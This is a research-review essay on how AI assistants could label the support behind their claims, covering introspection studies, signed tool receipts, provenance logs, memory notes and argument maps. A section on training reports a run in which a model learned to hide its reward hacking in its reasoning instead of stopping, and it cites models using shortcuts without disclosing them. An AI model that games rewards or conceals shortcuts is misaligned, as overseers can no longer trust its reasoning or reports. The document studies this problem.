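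The reply is right about long calculations, but it is a weaker argument for labels than it seems. Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the steps are explicit and the model would struggle without them, and in those cases a reader can already check the argument. The household needs more help with "this pump will probably beat 3.75", which a model may well produce in one step from a general impression of heat pumps. Written reasoning will also be necessary for fewer tasks as models improve. When Du and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that were already likely to be correct at the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Going from the 1.7B model to the 8B model without thinking raised it from 25 to 39 per cent.

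### Training a model on its labels

An accident at Google shows one way that training a model to label its claims honestly could go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

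If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Training had taught the model to mention its hacks less often rather than to stop hacking. Rewarding only the outcome doesn't make models disclose their shortcuts reliably either. When Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks that a shortcut could solve, the models learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

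The same thing could happen to labels. If users prefer answers with many "deduction" labels and few "judgment" labels, and the builder trains on those preferences, the easiest way for the model to improve its score is to relabel the same claims. It would be safer to reward labels that a separate labeller judges to match the support stated in the answer. That would make the labels describe the answer's argument more accurately, but it would teach the model nothing about how it actually reached the claim. The builder should also leave the chain of thought out of the reward. If the model is penalised because a private note such as "I don't remember where this figure comes from" conflicts with the label "calculated", training may remove the note and leave the label.

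Jia and colleagues tried to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning, instead of grading what the reasoning contains. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during training, so the useful information has to pass through the chain of thought. They trained small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families on arithmetic with hints, code repair and general mathematics. The methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings made the models less likely to follow wrong hints. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest assistants, or for advice.

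### What models know about themselves

A model might be able to report how it reached a claim even if its ordinary reasoning leaves this out. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and was caused in part by the internal state it describes. These two conditions are much like Šekrst's. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

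Comșa and Shanahan's positive example is more modest. Gemini 1.0 Pro was running at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. It correctly inferred that the setting was low from how consistent and predictable its replies had been. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the report, by way of the text. But any other reader of that text could have drawn the same conclusion. Similarly, a model that labels a claim by rereading its own answer is describing the support stated in that answer.

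In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models have better access to their own knowledge than an outsider does. They studied 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then compared this with the model's answer when asked which was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a model that differs only in its random starting point. The models judged grammar well, but their answers predicted a closely related model's probabilities about as well as their own. An experiment on word prediction gave the same result. An accurate report is therefore not enough to show self-knowledge, because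 the model may have needed only general knowledge to produce it.

Models can even misidentify which words they generated. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. A model either received a pair of words or received one word and supplied the second. It then had to identify where the second word came from.

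| When the question came | Correct about its own words | Correct about supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 100% | 47.9% to 100% in the examples given |
| After a block of other pairs | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When the models got no feedback on their answers, they did even worse on their own words after the delay, at 38.5 per cent, because they tended to attribute those words to the user. Their confidence didn't predict whether they were right. In a long conversation, an assistant that had guessed an electricity price of 25p might later say that the figure came from the household's bill. These models are well behind the current leaders. Checking the transcript would prevent the error, since it shows who wrote what.

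Training can improve self-report on some tasks. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of invented people with randomly generated preferences. The models could report these preferences to some extent, even though the training data contained only the choices. Further training in reporting made them more accurate, including about decisions that the training hadn't covered. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues found that a model needs far fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to explain a different model. This suggests that models have some advantage in explaining themselves, which Song and colleagues didn't find in models without such training.

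Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, an October study, looked for the physical basis of an accurate report. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same kind of task. For example, a model might choose between washing machines for Gregor Samsa by weighing up five features, including noise and price. In a separate conversation, they asked it how much weight it gave to each feature, so it couldn't work out the weights from its earlier choices. In the 32-billion-parameter model, good choices came long before good reports:

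| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. At 1,000 steps the model chose well but described its choices badly, so a builder can infer little about the quality of a self-report from competence at the task. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate when the researchers trained all of the models' layers. The 4B and 8B models' reports even tended to run opposite to their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

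Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. If a report comes from the same internal mechanism as the choice, the two patterns of contributions should overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

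This is the closest thing yet to a way of testing how a model reached a claim without trusting the model's own report. It still falls far short of certifying a label. The scores overlap, so the method can tell groups of models apart but can't classify a single model. The researchers treat a high score as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that it isn't. They also raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports happen to be right although they don't come from the process they describe. Weighing up five features of a washing machine is also much simpler than giving advice.

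### A direct test of the labels

None of these experiments asked a model whether it had deduced a claim, generalised from cases, drawn an analogy or repeated a source. A direct test would need tasks where researchers already know which of these the model did, and where the answer looks the same in each case. If the answers differed, the model could choose the right label just by reading its own text.

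Researchers can use training to control how a model reaches a claim, as in the work on preferences. Suppose they invent 200 heat pumps, each with its own energy prices and boiler. For 100 of them, they train a model on the break-even figure until it has memorised it. For the other 100, they give the model only the prices and the boiler's efficiency. They then ask for all 200 figures, each with a short calculation. Every answer should contain a figure and a division, but the model will recall the figures for the first group and calculate those for the second. The correct causal labels are therefore "testimony" for the first group and "deduction" for the second.

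The researchers would have to check that the training had worked, because the model might calculate a figure that it also remembers. They could do this by changing a price in the question. With gas at 8p per kWh instead of 6p, the break-even figure for the household's original bills falls from 3.75 to about 2.81, and a model that calculates will give the new figure instead of repeating 3.75. An outside reader who sees only the original answers should label about half of them correctly. Someone guessing would get between 86 and 114 of the 200 right about 95 per cent of the time, so a clearly higher score from the model would be evidence that it has information about how it reached its answers that the text doesn't show.

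The other kinds of support are harder to install, but researchers can vary the evidence in the prompt. If the forecast for a pump changes when the survey changes but not when the neighbour's story does, it depended on the survey. It still may not be a statistical generalization, since the model may have relied on the authority of whoever ran the survey. Cutting the sample from 500 houses to 5 would help distinguish the two. The smaller sample should make the model much less confident if it is generalising, but not necessarily if it is repeating the survey's conclusion. To test for analogy, researchers can change a detail of the neighbour's house, such as by giving it underfloor heating.

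Without special training, circuit tracing can reveal how a model reached some of its answers. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then recall Austin. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to interpret traces of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 100 questions of this kind, and found the intermediate step in 97. Suppressing the step made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made it more likely, so the step contributed to the answer. Researchers could ask a model whether it had identified the state first and compare its reply with the trace. They would need more questions that the model answers without this step, because on these 100 a model that always said yes would be right nearly every time. The automatic descriptions were also too coarse to capture the structure of arithmetic, so the method would have missed the two paths by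 which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

Whatever the tasks, the test should include claims with no support, because Mehta's models reported hints that weren't there. It should compare the model's labels with those of a similar model that reads the same answers, as Song and colleagues did. The researchers should keep some tasks out of training, and report separately how often claims the model labels "deduction" really came from deduction. They would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because two stages of the same Qwen3 model made similar choices but differed greatly in how well they described them.

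## Assigning labels from records instead of self-report

A model's account of how it reached a claim can be false, so a builder may prefer to take labels from the logs of the software that runs the model's searches and calculations. These logs can show where a claim's information came from.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a program that runs tools for an AI agent and checks the agent's answer against what the tools returned. When the model requests a search of the user's email, NabaOS runs the search and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as the senders' names. NabaOS signs it with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

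The signature formula in the paper leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although according to the text, changing the number would invalidate the signature. The omission matters little if the model can't edit stored receipts, but an outside auditor who didn't trust the company running the assistant would want both fields signed.

NabaOS gives the model the tool's output and the receipt number, and tells it to tag each factual claim with a category and a receipt. Basu adapts the categories from the Nyāya sources of knowledge, and each has its own check:

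| Model's tag | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Alice sent you 3 emails | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts match the claim |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The facts behind the inference appear in a receipt |
| Testimony | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | The program really fetched a page from that source |
| Absence | No emails matched | The search returned nothing |
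| Ungrounded | A claim with no tool evidence | None, so NabaOS flags it as unverifiable |

The paper also lists comparison as a category and proposes checking that each comparison is valid, but its step-by-step procedure has no such check. The check on inferences is also weak, because "Alice seems worried" passes if the search found emails from Alice, even if they were all cheerful.

To test the system, Basu built 1,800 agent answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, and planted errors in 1,200 of them. Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91 per cent of the errors, raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a classifier that looked for statistical signs of error in the text, caught 68 per cent with a 10 per cent false alarm rate.

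| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Each type of error appeared 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, which is 87 per cent, not 91. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

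An inference presented as tool output is the error most like a wrong support label, and NabaOS relies partly on the model's own tag to catch it. If the model tags its guess about Alice as direct tool output, NabaOS has to compare the claim's wording with the receipt, which is less reliable. Claude models supplied tags in about 92 per cent of answers, GPT-4 in 88 per cent and open-weight models in 85 per cent. These figures include wrong tags, so a model that tagged every claim "direct tool output" would score 100 per cent. Annotators had recorded the correct category for every claim in the test, so Basu could have measured how accurate the tags were, but the paper gives no such figure.

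The test also involved no users, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Still, claims with no tool evidence behind them were correct 71.2 per cent of the time, so a label such as "no source given" shouldn't look like a warning that the claim is false.

### What an alarm means

Two thirds of the test answers contained an error, which is far more than an assistant's users would normally meet. The proportion matters because it determines how many alarms are true. If *p* is the share of answers that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty answers that the system catches and *f* the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are true is

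*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, NabaOS would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 36 of the 900 sound answers. About 72 per cent of its 127 alarms would be correct.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Alarms per 1,000 answers | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, as in the test | 620 | 98% |
| 10% | 127 | 72% |
| 1% | 49 | 19% |

If the detection rate is 87 per cent, the middle figure changes only to 71 per cent. The false alarm rate matters much more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, four alarms in five would be false, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

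Users would tolerate an alarm more easily if it named the mismatch. Someone who reads "The answer says 5 emails, but the search returned 3" can resolve it quickly, whereas someone who reads "unreliable" has to find the problem first. An alarm can do this for counts and facts but not for inferences, because the receipt contains nothing that could show an inference to be wrong.

### Whether tool output is perception or testimony

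Basu treats direct tool output as perception, with the highest confidence, and a cited web page as testimony. But a web page also reaches the model through a tool. When an assistant fetches the heat pump brochure, "the brochure gives a life of 20 years" reports what the tool returned, while "the pump lasts 20 years" repeats the maker's claim. If the model tags the second sentence as direct tool output, the check can pass because the figure of 20 matches the receipt, and the household would then see the maker's claim marked with the highest confidence.

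*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for agents with long-term memory that more carefully separates events the software captured itself from reports that somebody sent. A genuine message from the user can support the claim that the user said something, but it can never count as a direct observation that what they said is true. Likewise, a receipt for the brochure supports only the statement that the brochure gives 20 years.

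Testimony, as defined here, includes accepting a claim because a system reports it, which covers nearly all tool output. Even a smart meter's reading depends on the meter being accurate. A calculator's output is an exception because anyone can redo the sum. Readers would still check a meter reading and a claim in a brochure in different ways, so a builder could reasonably use "measured", "from a document" and "calculated" as separate labels. If the builder records each tool's type once, software can assign these labels without asking the model. Some tools need two types. An email search measures the number of messages, but their contents are testimony from the senders.

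Records can also show when several sources share one origin. He and Yu count two items as independent only if they have no original source in common. If 500 retailers' pages all recorded the maker's brochure as their origin, the software would count them as one source. Most web pages don't record their origin, so this works best on material that the assistant has summarised or copied itself.

The researchers tried their rules on 24 hand-written cases, which contained 19 claims that the system should qualify or withhold and 5 that it should release unqualified. Their system released none of the 19 unqualified and all of the 5. A simpler rule that checked only source tags released 18 of the 19 unqualified. The cases were structured data written to exercise the rules and no language model took part, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, but not how well software could extract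 such claims from ordinary prose.

### Wording set by source and confidence

Instead of adding a visible label, an assistant can let the source of a claim determine how firmly it words the claim. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a layer of software that does this. It records whether an answer came from the model's training, a retrieved document, an inference or something the user said in the same session. It also estimates confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then looks up the wording in a fixed table:

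| Source | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Plain assertion |
| Retrieved document | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Plain assertion |
| Inference | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| Told by the user | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

Under the table's rules, an assistant can never plainly assert an inferred claim, even when the inference is a sound deduction. For the heat pump, it would write "I believe the break-even figure is 3.75" but could state flatly that the pump lasts 20 years, because that figure came from a document. It would sound more certain of the maker's claim than of the arithmetic. Splitting the inference row in two, with one row for calculations that software has repeated and one for all other inferences, would fix this.

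Cochinescu tested the layer on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model with half a billion parameters, which knew the capitals of 45 out of 60 countries. The inferences went from a capital to its continent by a fixed list, so they were deductions. Across 120 simulated conversations, the share of false claims that the assistant stated plainly was:

| Version | Plainly stated falsehoods |
|---|---|
| Asserts everything | 8.7% |
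| Wording set by confidence alone | 3.05% |
| Wording set by source and confidence | 1.82% |

Before the test, Cochinescu decided that using the source should lower the rate by at least 2 percentage points. The rate fell by only 1.2 points, so the source rules failed. Most of the improvement came from confidence. The lightly hedged claims were 96.8 per cent correct, and 609 of the 660 were inferences, so a reader who took the light hedges as signs of doubt would have doubted answers that were nearly always correct.

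The layer estimated confidence in two ways and used the lower figure. One was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The other came from asking the same question eight more times, with some randomness, and counting how often the new answers agreed with the original. To compare the two, Cochinescu ran the layer with each estimate alone and calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a correct claim gets firmer wording than an incorrect one (ties count as half, and guessing scores 0.5).

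| Measure of confidence | AUC | Light hedges that were correct | Plain assertions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.41 | 96% | 80% |
| Agreement across samples | 0.66 | 97% | 95% |

When the table used word probability, its wording was a misleading guide to which claims were right. The model could give wrong answers with high probability, such as a country's former capital at an average of 0.94. The table turned such errors into plain assertions but kept a light hedge on accurate inferences. Word probability scored 0.57 without the source rules, so the low score came from combining the two and doesn't show that word probability is misleading in general.

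Agreement across samples did better, but it required eight extra answers for each new fact. There were only 60 facts, and when the analysis accounts for this, the uncertainty range for both scores includes 0.5. A much larger model might also behave differently. The safest lesson for a builder is to test the confidence measure and the wording rules together, since a rule that looks cautious can put hedges in the wrong places.

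A false sentence can be based on an accurate record, as happened with the layer's log of corrections. The assistant could admit an error only if the log contained a matching change, and all 42 of its acknowledgements passed that check. The standard admission gave the old value with the words "I said", but in 10 of the 31 admissions that the assistant wrote out, it had not given that value earlier in the conversation. The check confirmed only that a stored value had changed, not that the assistant had stated the old one.

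### Retrieved, seen, cited and used

A document can be retrieved without affecting the answer. The search selects it, other software fits it into the model's prompt, and the model may then use it, cite it, do both or do neither. A label such as "from the survey" could be true of one step but not the next.

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record that links each claim in an answer to its evidence, and they report several failures from their own company's systems. In one experiment, the search selected a passage containing the answer for 221 questions, but in 118 cases the software cut the answer out before the prompt reached the model. A log of selected documents would wrongly indicate that the model had received the answer in those cases, so builders should log the final prompt as well as the search results. A repaired version of the software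 kept the answer in all 221 cases, though the experiment didn't measure whether the model's answers improved.

Checking whether a document supports a claim proved harder. Ozturk and Aydiner tried scoring support by how many words a claim shared with its evidence. Contradicted claims scored 0.89 on average, higher than the 0.78 for supported claims. Changing a number or adding "not" can make a claim contradict its evidence while keeping nearly all the same words. If a brochure gives a life of 20 years and the assistant writes 25, the overlap is almost perfect.

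They also built a separate detector for contradictions, which compared numbers, dates, names and negations. On constructed examples, it caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones. On real answers from a model, the main version caught 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones. Leaving aside 40 borderline answers, only 42 per cent of its flags were correct. The two sets were labelled differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but NabaOS, which was tested on planted errors, could likewise do worse on real ones.

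A correct citation doesn't show that the model used the document. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) audits citations by removing each retrieved document in turn, having the model answer again, and measuring how much the answer and its citations change. In its worked example, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received ten documents and had to decide whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. But removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output enough for the system to class that document as influential, while removing one of the cited documents did not.

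This is a single example, and the measure has a serious weakness because it counts changes in wording. The ten documents averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the two below the threshold must have averaged more than 0.8. Removing almost any document seems to have made the model rewrite its answer, so the scores are weak evidence of what each document contributed. The system also sets its threshold for each question so that about half the documents usually count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi ran the rest of their audit on 7,405 questions but left out the removal test because of its cost.

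Wallat and colleagues (2025), cited by Ozturk and Aydiner, provide better evidence for the general point. In the settings they studied, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. A model can write "20 years" from training and then attach a brochure that happens to agree. A household can still use the brochure to check the claim. The label "supported by the brochure" would be accurate, but "taken from the brochure" might not be.

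### Labels in stored memory

Many assistants save short notes about earlier conversations, and summarising tends to remove words such as "reportedly". A household might mention that a neighbour thinks the local grid can't support more heat pumps, and months later the assistant might state the neighbour's opinion as fact. In earlier work, Kwon found that 55 per cent of notes drawn from conversational hearsay no longer indicated that the information was hearsay, compared with 7 per cent of notes drawn from business email.

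*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether the form of a label helps it survive compression. Each of 60 claims appeared in two notes with the same content. One put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines with headings such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each compressed the notes along with seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the result then judged whether the claim still appeared with its qualification.

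| Test | Qualification survived with headings | Qualification survived in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Headings helped by about 15 points in each test, and Kwon published the prediction for the last test before running it. Making the bracketed note longer didn't help. The word limits were very tight, and the effect was small when the models had more room. Even with headings, Haiku dropped most qualifications, often because it dropped the whole claim, which is less harmful than keeping the claim without its qualification. With a 25-word limit, Haiku stored 11 per cent of the claims with headings as plain facts, compared with 28 per cent of those with bracketed notes.

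The headings worked poorly when sources disagreed. In one note, the sales team said the Helsinki office managed a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. Both sources had to go on a single "SOURCE" line, so the disagreement was easily lost. A memory format should therefore allow several sources for each claim.

It would be safer still for software to store the label in a separate database field, outside the text that the model rewrites, and reattach it whenever the assistant retrieves the note. He and Yu go further and treat every summary as a new item linked to its source material. Under their rules, a model's guess can enter memory as a hypothesis but can never become an observed event, however often the assistant retrieves and restates it. If the user later withdraws a statement, the software can also find the conclusions that depended on it.

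### From the source to the inference

Records can show much about where the information behind a claim came from, but what kind of support the claim has is a separate question. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, distinguishes the events that influenced a conclusion from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false note in memory can cause an agent to act, but it doesn't justify the action, even if a complete log shows that the agent read the note.

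For the heat pump, good records would leave these questions open:

| Claim | What records could establish | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even is 3.75 | The prices came from the bill, and repeating the sum gives the same result | Whether the sum includes every relevant cost |
| This pump will probably beat 3.75 | The survey was in the prompt and reports 400 pumps out of 500 | Whether this house resembles those in the survey |
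| Heating will get cheaper, as it did next door | The user described the neighbour's house | Whether the two houses differ in a way that matters |
| The pump will last 20 years | The brochure gives that figure | Whether the maker has good grounds for it |

Software can check the inference as well as its inputs only for arithmetic, where it can rerun the calculation. Basu proposes this for agents whose tool calls NabaOS can't observe. To tell a statistical generalization from an analogy, a builder still needs one of the error-prone classifiers that read the argument in the answer.

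The two methods work best together if the records can override the classifier. If the classifier assigns "from a source" but the software fetched no such source and the user supplied none, the label should change to "no source given". If it assigns "follows from these figures" and repeating the calculation gives a different result, the assistant should correct the claim before showing it. Records can't override the label "judgment", because a log of everything the model read is compatible with both a good judgment and a bad one.

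Nobody has yet tested such a combination end to end. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their collection that covers the whole chain from an agent's actions to the support for its claims, and few systems that protect their records against later changes. That protection matters most in a dispute. If a household claims that bad advice cost it money, the company that ran the assistant will usually hold the only copy of the log.

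## Showing the support as an argument map

A label describes one claim at a time, so readers still have to work out from the prose what would follow if that claim were false. An *argument map* is a diagram of claims, with links showing which ones support or oppose others, so readers can trace those consequences. Most studies are of students who drew their own maps, but researchers have recently tested maps that language models draw for users.

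### Which claim supports which

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a common way of drawing argument maps. Reasons go beneath the claim they support, under a green bracket marked "because", and objections go under a red bracket marked "however". Premises that support the claim only in combination share a bracket, while a premise that supports it independently gets its own. A dashed border marks an unstated premise.

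Suppose the household's neighbour does have underfloor heating. Written as an indented list, a map of the running-cost argument might look like this:

- The pump will be cheaper to run than the boiler.
  - *Because* it needs to deliver more than 3.75 units of heat per unit of electricity, *and* it probably will.
    - *Because* 400 of 500 monitored pumps did, *and* (unstated) their houses resemble this one.
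  - *Because* heating became cheaper next door after a pump was installed, *and* the two houses are alike.
    - *However*, the neighbour has underfloor heating.

The first reason needs both of its premises. The second is a separate argument, and the underfloor heating could defeat it without affecting the survey. The map leaves out the 20-year lifetime the maker gives for the pump, because that affects whether the pump pays for itself but not what it costs to run each year. In a labelled paragraph, "it lasts 20 years (from a source)" might come straight after the forecast, and readers could easily think it supported the forecast.

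But the map uses the same word, "because", to link both the survey and the neighbour's experience to their conclusions. It doesn't show that readers should ask about the sample in the first case and about differences between the two houses in the second. Whoever builds the map could add that information with support labels. These fit better on the links than on the boxes, because a kind of inference describes a step between claims.

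### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The logician Richard Whately suggested drawing arguments as trees in 1826, but the method involved so much writing and rewriting that it did not spread. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had more influence with *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which divides an argument into six parts. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a short guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, defines each part. They apply to the heat-pump forecast as follows:

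| Part | Role | Heat-pump forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument tries to establish | This pump will beat 3.75 |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | 400 of 500 monitored pumps did |
| Warrant | The rule that makes it reasonable to go from the data to the claim | A pump will usually do what most pumps in similar houses do |
| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | Probably |
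| Backing | What gives the warrant its authority | Evidence that performance depends mainly on the type of house |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the warrant does not apply | This house has small old radiators |

The warrant is the part of Toulmin's model most like a support label. The label "statistical generalization" names a type of warrant, whereas in the model the writer states the rule itself. The full rule takes longer to read, but it lets readers see that the inference depends on the houses being similar, even if they don't know how statistical generalizations fail.

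Dstl says a rebuttal contradicts the claim, which goes further than the guide's own definition. Small old radiators would weaken the survey's support for the forecast, but this pump might still exceed 3.75. A map should therefore show the radiators as an objection to the link between the survey and the forecast, which isn't possible in software that lets users object only to claims.

### What students learn by drawing maps

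Argument mapping became popular in teaching once software made the diagrams easy to change. In the late 1990s, a project at the University of Melbourne developed a program called Reason!Able, the forerunner of Rationale. In a typical exercise, students read a short text and map its argument, which can be hard even for people with training in philosophy.

van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Their scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies of courses that used mapping most intensively. For comparison, other analyses had found a rise of about 0.11 over an ordinary semester and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general. These comparisons involve different students and tests, and at that time nobody had randomly assigned students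 to courses with and without mapping.

Cullen and colleagues gave LSAT reasoning questions to 105 Princeton students before and after a mapping seminar, and to a comparison group of 56 other students at the same times. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The seminar group's lower starting scores may explain part of this difference, which shrank from 2.1 questions to 1.5 when the researchers adjusted for them. The researchers could not assign students at random, and the comparison group had no special training in argument analysis. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of a semester spent analysing arguments with detailed feedback.

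A newer meta-analysis by Lin and colleagues (2026) covers 14 studies of argument visualization in higher education. According to a summary from Fairleigh Dickinson University, where one of the researchers teaches, the tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing. The benefits were greatest for multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language. They were also greater with focused instruction than when the tools were used throughout a course, which is hard to reconcile with van Gelder's finding that more intensive use brought larger gains. The summary doesn't give any effect sizes, so it can't be used to check the figure of 0.7.

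Whatever the true size of the effect, these students learned by making maps. Those in the Princeton seminar spent about five and a half hours a week on their exercises alone, while someone who asks an assistant about a heat pump might look at a finished map for a minute.

### Maps and text with the same content

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested finished maps on 204 people recruited online. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for an answer as a map, then turned that map into text with headings and bullet points. Each box in the map showed a few words, and the full sentence appeared when the reader pointed at the box. Readers could also open and close branches.

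107 participants solved verbal puzzles, such as finding when someone could have gone to the park from a list of that person's movements, or putting seven objects in order from clues. The other 97 solved visual puzzles like those that Cohen and colleagues used. Some people in each group saw maps and the rest saw text. Everyone answered 15 puzzles, first on their own and then again after reading the AI's reasoning. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the puzzles.

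| Difference between maps and text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 14.4 points lower | Not significant |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | Not significant | 18.6 points higher |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points higher | 23.3 points lower |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
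| Mental effort, on a seven-point scale | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

A builder who chose formats by their satisfaction ratings would therefore use text for verbal puzzles and maps for visual ones, and people would make worse decisions in both cases. On hard verbal puzzles, maps reduced overreliance by 19.9 points. They didn't help on easy ones, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, so that comparison is weak.

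The types of error help explain why the two kinds of puzzle gave opposite results. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 maps that led to wrong answers. Half of the maps contained a false conclusion drawn from sound evidence, mostly on verbal puzzles, and 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence, especially about the pictures. A reader can find a bad inference by following the map's links, but has to check the picture to find an error in how the map describes it. Similarly, a map might show the household which gas price the break-even figure depends on, but they would have to check the bill to find that someone had mistyped it.

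The maps seem to have made people worse at solving visual puzzles, not simply more trusting. The clearest change was that people rejected more right answers, and when the AI was wrong, they found the right answer less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps gave people a false sense of understanding, and note that people spent less time on these puzzles with maps (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). But a false sense of understanding should have made people accept more wrong answers, rather than reject more right ones.

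The benefit on verbal puzzles also depended on the reader's *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers measured it with four statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." On verbal puzzles, maps reduced overreliance by 19.5 points among people who scored high but made no reliable difference among people who scored low. High scorers also rated the maps as less usable, less satisfying and less helpful than text. Across both kinds of puzzle, maps reduced overreliance more among people with a greater need for cognition, but also increased underreliance more.

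Even the result for hard verbal puzzles might not hold for a more accurate assistant. Four of the ten hard puzzles came with wrong answers, so a 19.9-point fall in overreliance should have raised the share of good decisions by about 8 points. It rose by only 5.7, which implies that people with maps rejected about 4 per cent more of the right answers. If both effects stayed the same with an assistant that was wrong on 10 of 100 hard puzzles, maps would stop people from accepting two wrong answers but make them reject about three right ones. The 4 per cent could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that maps would do harm, but they are a reason to test maps at realistic error rates.

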